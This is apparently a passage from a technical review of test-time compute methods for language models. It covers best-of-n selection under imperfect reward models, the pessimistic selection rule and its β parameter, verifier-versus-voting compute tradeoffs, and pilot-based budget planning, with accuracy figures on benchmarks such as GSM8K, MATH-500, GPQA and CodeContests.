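The rule mainly saves samples and barely changes overall accuracy. In the declining cases, it recovers only part of the loss. With the first reward model, stopping at 32 samples would have given 15.8% accuracy in those cases, twice what the rule gave. But it would have lowered accuracy over all cases by 4.7 points, so a fixed small n is no substitute for the rule.

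The rule assumes that the correct answers form the higher distribution. Using the answer key, Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher average in 11% of cases. In most of these, the rule never triggers because the lower distribution also has the smaller spread. Stopping could do harm in 1.4% of cases, where accuracy would have dipped and then recovered. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the averages would reduce that to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of all cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%. The rule can also fail in ways these percentages don't capture, because real scores are often far from normal and the answers to a question may all be wrong, leaving no correct group to find.

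### Limiting how much selection can favour one answer

Best-of-n can make an overrated answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample. The *pessimistic* rule of Huang and colleagues puts a limit on that factor that doesn't grow with n. It gives each answer the weight

$$w = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{score}-\lambda)}{\beta}$$

and returns an answer with probability proportional to its weight. The user chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1 over the pool. Answers that score below λ can't win. If scores run from 0 to 1, the rule can multiply the probability of any answer by at most about 1/β, however many samples there are.

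Take the earlier question with p = 0.3 where one sample in a thousand is a wrong answer that outscores everything else. Suppose that the overrated answer scores 1, correct answers 0.9 and all other answers 0. Best-of-n accuracy falls to 37% at n = 1,000 and continues towards zero. With the pessimistic rule and a very large pool, accuracy depends on β instead:

| β | Accuracy with a very large pool |
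|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 0% |

A large β lets some low-scoring answers through, and a tiny β makes the rule almost as greedy as best-of-n. For right-or-wrong tasks, Huang and colleagues' analysis suggests a β of about ε√p, up to a constant factor, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the question. Here that β is 0.035, which gives 99.4%. Neither ε nor p is known for a new question, so in practice the user has to tune β on labelled data. Accuracy can still decline as n grows, but not below the bound that the chosen β guarantees.

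In the experiments with Phi-3-Mini and four trained reward models, the pessimistic rule had a higher average than best-of-8,192 in 8 of 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample and the pessimistic rule left it about the same (a gain of 0.9%, with an equally large margin of error). The comparison also somewhat favors the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues reported its results for the best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n might have matched it, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong tasks.

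### What a higher ceiling costs

A method with a higher maximum accuracy can still be less accurate than a simpler one at practical compute budgets. *When to Solve, When to Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with a generative verifier, a language model fine-tuned to reason in writing about a solution before judging it. The verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. Below 8 times, using the extra compute to sample more answers and vote on them worked better.

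Singhi and colleagues fitted a rule for dividing a compute budget between generating solutions and verifying them. The number of solutions should grow with compute to the power 0.57, and the number of checks per solution with compute to the power 0.39. With 100 times the compute, the model would generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about 6 times as often.

Iyengar compared fixed rules of this kind with plans based on a labelled pilot. His planner uses the pilot to forecast the result of each way of using the budget, then picks the best. He calibrated it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The table shows how far each approach fell short of the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets of 16 to 1,024 units, where each answer or verdict uses one unit. Eight separate language-model judges supplied the verdicts. Iyengar adapted the power-law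 rule from the one by Singhi and colleagues.

| Approach | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a pilot | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| Power-law rule | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |
| Always one verdict per answer | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Always nine verdicts per answer | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |

On GPQA, sampling nine verdicts per answer raises the limit, but always doing so was the worst rule, because a budget of 16 then covers only one answer and leaves no alternative to choose. On MATH-500, the extra verdicts don't raise the limit, so nearly any rule that avoids them does well.

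Other fixed rules failed in other settings. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct, a fixed acceptance threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short, compared with 0.33 for planned thresholds. The plan used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On MATH with a simulated verifier, always using the strongest generator fell 12.35 points short, mainly because a single answer from it exceeded the smallest budgets. But with real unit tests on CodeContests, the same rule was only 0.32 points worse than planning, a difference that could be due to chance.

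Planning can work even if the pilot's forecasts are mediocre, because the planner only has to rank the options. On CodeContests, the pilot's largest forecast errors averaged 3 to 9 points, depending on the budget. But most of the error was common to all the options, and the chosen option fell at most 1.2 points short of the best.

With a yes/no verifier, sampling can stop at the first accepted answer to a question, because a second accepted answer is no more likely to be correct. This requires no pilot. In Iyengar's simulations based on CodeContests and its public tests, stopping early gave about the same accuracy as using the full compute budget on every problem and used 5% to 25% less compute. Using the saved compute on problems that still had no accepted program, and updating the choice of generator along the way, raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average.
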